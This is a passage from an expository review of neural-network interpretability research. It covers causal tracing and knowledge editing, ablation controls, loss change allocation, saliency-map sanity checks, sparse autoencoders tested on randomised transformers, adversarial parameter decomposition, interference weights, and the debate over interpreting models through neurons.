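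Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to explain. This can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because they got a similar result with other editing methods and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing activations gave similar results.

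"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and an edit elsewhere may be able to override it. The paper says that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of two models that write by filling in masked words, and found 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers with larger tracing effects generally gave better edits. Both studies seem to compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer. Tracing might therefore help find a good region to edit in some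 models without showing where any particular fact is stored. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) fits this reading, since it reports that the same layer was the best place to edit most facts.

Tracing results for a single fact are also unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The choice of replacement matters too. In GPT-2 XL, the best group of five attention layers restored 20.2% of the lost probability under noise. When Li and Janson used an optimal constant instead, the best group restored 42.6%, while the share restored by a stretch of apparently unimportant layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

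A successful edit is no better than damage as proof of where an ability is stored. Earlier work had found 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to training all the heads. They then tried 24 heads individually. Five worked as well as the full set, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

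### Controls and paired tests

Neuropsychologists often look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part ruins ability A but not B, and damage to another part ruins B but not A. A single dissociation might only mean that A is more fragile. For example, removing DeepSeek-R1's super experts harmed its mathematics far more than its perplexity, but mathematics might simply be easier to disrupt. A double dissociation rules out that explanation, but it doesn't show where an ability is stored, since different transistors in the microprocessor were necessary for different games without storing them. Peng and colleagues' evidence on memory is stronger because they also showed that the memorised sequences could return after attention resets.

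A control should do as much damage as the real ablation, as well as remove the same number of parts. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in depth and in their effects on the task and the model's output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backup heads, which ranked above other heads only 40% of the time. The backups are therefore specific to the heads they compensate for, and not a general response to damage. The control also needs an equally good intervention, because Wang and Veitch's random heads had looked useless with the simple edit.

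Testing whether a part is needed and whether it is enough also helps to tell the possibilities apart. If a part is enough but not needed, it probably has a duplicate. A part that is needed but not enough requires further tests, because it could hold the ability, provide access to it or supply a constant. A part that is neither may be irrelevant or a dormant backup, and researchers have to remove other parts to find out which. Gong and colleagues did this, then tested the heads they found. When they removed the main heads and held these at their original outputs, the right name's lead fell sharply, so the change in these heads' output caused the repair. Adding them to the known circuit cut a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

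None of these tests has a known right answer to check against, and comparing two methods of location shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a test for methods that remove knowledge from language models, avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store the knowledge before the model is trained on it. Researchers can then measure how precisely a method finds those parameters, though ordinary training may not confine knowledge to such a clearly defined set.

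### Following the loss through training

Another approach avoids damage altogether. In 2019, Lan, Liu and colleagues, in *LCA*, divided the fall in training loss among the parameters that produced it. At each step, parameter i receives the credit

A_i = (slope of the loss with respect to θ_i) × (change in θ_i)

A parameter's loss change allocation (LCA) for a training step is the slope of the loss, calculated over the whole training set, multiplied by the change in the parameter. If the slope is −2 and the parameter rises by 0.01, its LCA is −0.02, and the negative value means that the parameter helped reduce the loss. A parameter that moves a long way where the slope is zero has an LCA of zero, so LCA avoids the main problem with measuring distance. The LCA values for all parameters and steps add up to the total change in loss, apart from a small numerical error. Damage scores don't add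 up in this way, as the backup heads show.

Lan and colleagues applied this to small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a ResNet, an average of 50.7% of the parameters helped at each step. Most parameters alternated between helping and hurting, and no fixed group did all the learning. Over the whole run, changes to the last layer raised the loss. Freezing that layer at its random initial values made the other layers help less, but this effect was smaller than the harm avoided. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that resetting a ResNet's last layer to its initial values reduces accuracy only slightly.

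LCA describes how a network learned, which isn't the same as where the finished network stores the result. Each parameter's share of the credit depends on the path training took, even though the total doesn't. In the one-weight model with a scale parameter, γ rose from 1 to 1.25 and w from 0 to 0.75. With a loss of half the squared error, γ gets 8% of the credit and w gets 92%. If γ had made its whole move while w was still 0, it would have got no credit, although the final network would be identical.

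LCA also gives no credit to a parameter that never changes, even if the network relies on that parameter's random starting value, as the MNIST network relied on the initial weights of its upper layers. LCA needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step, so it is much slower than ordinary training, which limits it to small and medium-sized models.

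## Interpretability methods tested on randomised and ablated weights

Researchers can also use resets and ablations to test interpretability methods. A method meant to show what a network has learned should give different results once that learning is removed. Results that stay the same with random weights must come from the input, the network's architecture or the method itself.

### Randomising layers under a saliency map

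A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score of the predicted class would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether more elaborate maps also depend on the weights. They re-randomised image networks from the output layer downwards, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights remained. At each stage they compared the map with the one from the trained network. In a separate test they re-randomised a single layer and kept the others.

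The plain gradient map changed when the weights were randomised, as did the map from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter with no learned parameters. They can look convincing because people expect the map for a bird classifier to highlight the bird's outline.

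Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, and their result depends on how one compares the maps. Suppose an image has the four pixels (0, 0, 1, 1), and its gradient is (2, −1, 3, 1) before randomisation and (−1, 2, −2, −3) afterwards. The maps are then (0, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, −2, −3). Both highlight the last two pixels if one ignores the signs, because the image is zero elsewhere. Adebayo and colleagues likewise found that in real networks the bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

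The single-layer test also requires a layer whose re-randomisation changes the predictions. Many residual blocks can be re-randomised with little effect on the predictions, in which case an accurate map should barely change either.

Later critics questioned what the test measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation did as well on this test as the plain gradient. It highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. When a picture contains only one object, an outline of that object may be a reasonable map for the trained network, so a similar map from a random network doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the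 outcome also depends on the randomisation technique. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A method could therefore pass because its map became noisy, so passing doesn't show that the original map was correct.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Many researchers interpret language models with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's activation vector x from a few directions out of a large set:

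x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Most of the numbers z are zero for any given token. The method assumes superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. Ideally, each direction d, or latent, corresponds to one concept.

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict which marked tokens in other passages activate the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

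In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What remains of training |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Re-initialised to checkpoint 0 | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
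| Re-randomised except for embeddings and output layer | The same, plus the trained embeddings and output layer |
| Control: trained, with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding | All the later weights, but no information about which token is which |

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained and randomised scores differed more in small models, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of the trained and randomised versions about equally well.

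A transformer with random weights still receives the same vector every time a given word appears. If that vector is a sparse mixture Dz of underlying features z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, a mixture of the same features in new directions. An autoencoder can find those directions even though the model is untrained. In toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects explains their main result.

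Heap and colleagues did find one difference, in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model this spread grew in later layers, whereas in the randomised models most latents responded to one or a few particular tokens in every layer. A latent that responds only to one word is easy to describe, so it can score as well as one that responds to an abstract idea. They therefore conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found learned computations, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which draws on comments by other interpretability researchers, calls the results valid but attributes them partly to the automated scoring.

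Later controls randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept each of the autoencoder's directions close to its random starting value, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and scores were also similar on a test of editing facts through the latents. This baseline was only partly random, since up to 36% of each direction's squared length could still be learned. When the directions were completely frozen, one type of autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60.

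Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four autoencoder types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, the type that Heap and colleagues mainly used, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right directions.

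Some measures do separate trained from random models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high description scores for a random GPT-2, but autoencoders started from different random seeds did not find the same features in it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) distinguished a trained SmolLM2 from a random copy in all ten layers by measuring how unevenly the directions share the available space, though it tested only one pair of models. But *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) found that the standard measures again failed to separate a trained physics transformer from an untrained one.

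A method that reads the transformer's own dimensions, without an autoencoder, did better on this control. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the method found none of 175 candidate features in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between token embeddings that persist through the random layers, much as in the calculation with WD.

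### Splitting weight matrices by adversarial ablation

Autoencoders divide up activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead, and use ablation to decide where to divide them. Their method, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, is called adversarial parameter decomposition. It trains the pieces while the original model stays fixed:

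1. Write each weight matrix as W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction v of the input and writes one direction u of the output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small.
2. Use a second network to give every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from full to none.
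4. Run the model with these altered weights and measure the KL divergence from its normal output. Choose some values of m at random, and use gradient ascent to find others that do as much damage as possible.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance network to reduce this divergence. Penalise high importance, and penalise pieces that are important for many tokens.

The search in step 4 makes the ablation adversarial. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed them together could count both as unnecessary. Removing only one shifts the output by 5, and an adversarial search is likely to find this. The opposite happened in Zhang and colleagues' networks, where layers could be reset separately but not together.

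The requirement also makes the method less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow copies, each marked as necessary for a few inputs, because the copies marked as unnecessary may still be switched on, and together they would make the output too large. When Braun and colleagues allowed more pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders, which imitate an MLP with sparse features, used more features when allowed more.

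The model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The method split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. Each token needed 205 of them on average. The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model without the remainder Δ.

| Strength of the subcomponents | Loss | Share of training compute that reached this loss (%) |
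|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random strengths between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Full if g is above 0, otherwise none | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Strength equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Full if g is above 0.5, otherwise none | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Keeping only the pieces with g above 0.5 raises perplexity by about 36%. The original model had reached that loss after 8% of its training, so the selected pieces miss much of what it learned later. In the adversarial tests, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths and 25.3 after 160 steps. Some combinations of pieces that the method marks as unnecessary can therefore still ruin the output. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such combinations would not necessarily be desirable.

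Many pieces are easy to describe. One in the second layer's query matrix, labelled L1.Attn.q:308, responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. A piece in the same layer's key matrix responds to words that often precede such verbs, such as "there" in "there is". Most query and key pieces have weights in all six attention heads, so a study that ablated one head at a time could miss what the heads do together.

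The pieces also balanced accuracy against the number of active parts better than transcoders trained in the usual way. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the transcoders adapted less well to objectives other than their own. Braun and colleagues used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons, a small demonstration that the pieces affect behaviour predictably.

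### Large weights that only do harm

A mechanism can also contain connections that training did not select for. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for these in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has no normalisation layers, so its paths are fixed products of matrices. Other researchers have removed LayerNorm to get similar simplicity.

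The study examined virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another. If e_i is the embedding of token i and o_j is the output vector for token j, the virtual weight from i to j along the direct path is o_j · e_i. This is how much seeing token i adds to the score of token j as the next token. The model has 4,096 tokens and therefore almost 17 million such weights, but they all come from two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't set each virtual weight independently.

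Suppose three output tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). An input token with the embedding (2, 0) adds 2 to the first token's score, as intended, but also adds 1.6 to the third token's score. If the third token never follows this input, the 1.6 is unwanted. A connection like this, which is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, is called an interference weight.

Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with transcoder features and a correction for the transcoder's errors. They expanded the whole model into 331 million virtual weights and measured two properties of these weights.

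Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w from an input token to an output token with probability p, it is approximately the average of

½ · w² · p(1 − p)

over the training data, counting zero wherever the input token is absent. A weight of 4 to an output with a probability of one in a million gives 0.000008 when its input is present. A weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.105, about 13,000 times as much.

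Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is ablated, so a positive value means that the weight improves predictions. If token j is the wrong answer, removing a weight w to it changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w)))

For any positive w this is negative, so the loss falls.

In the main example, the model has read the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" as far as "IN" and should predict "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the weights are ranked by effectiveness, the one to "T" comes first and the one to "E" second, and both tokens are plausible continuations of a word in capitals.

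A weight's size sometimes indicates how helpful it is. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text connect it to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised loss more at every level of pruning.

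The great majority of the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but training also left many weights that did slight harm. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones.

The size of a connection is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses it, unless one also knows when the connection is active and whether its target is ever plausible. This adds to the evidence from Llama-7B, where zeroing the 7,000 largest ordinary weights did little harm. However, virtual weights are not interchangeable with ordinary ones, because changing one parameter cannot remove one virtual weight on its own. The study also covers only one tiny model, whose training loss was still falling when training stopped.

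### Weights, neurons or components

Pruning 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, roughly 17 times the model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would give a shorter description, but researchers disagree about what those units should be.

In October, Cammarata (2026) argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* for interpreting networks through their neurons, meaning the hidden units of MLPs or the channels of an image network. Autoencoders became popular partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to weak tools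 and flaws in the network's design, and finds that with ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

Others are unconvinced by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

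More systematic work supports part of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that describing a computation takes no more MLP neurons than autoencoder features. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts in one mixture-of-experts model and zeroed the others, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

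inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Each neuron may be readable while the full explanation of a single prediction keeps getting longer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, although the inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated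 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. This fits the earlier evidence that abilities are often spread out, and it suggests that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. In practical tests, selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

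Neurons have one clear advantage over individual weights. Merging a scale parameter into a weight matrix can change the size of the weights without changing the function the network computes. Mixing two neurons would generally change that function, because the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately. This argument applies only to MLPs, since attention layers have no such neurons. The subcomponents of Braun and colleagues offer most in attention layers, because they can span more than one head.

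Within an MLP, the two approaches overlap because a neuron's contribution to the down-projection is a piece of the form uvᵀ, where v picks out that neuron and u is its vector of output weights. Parameter decomposition can therefore produce single neurons as its pieces if they best satisfy its ablation tests, or it can combine several neurons if they don't.
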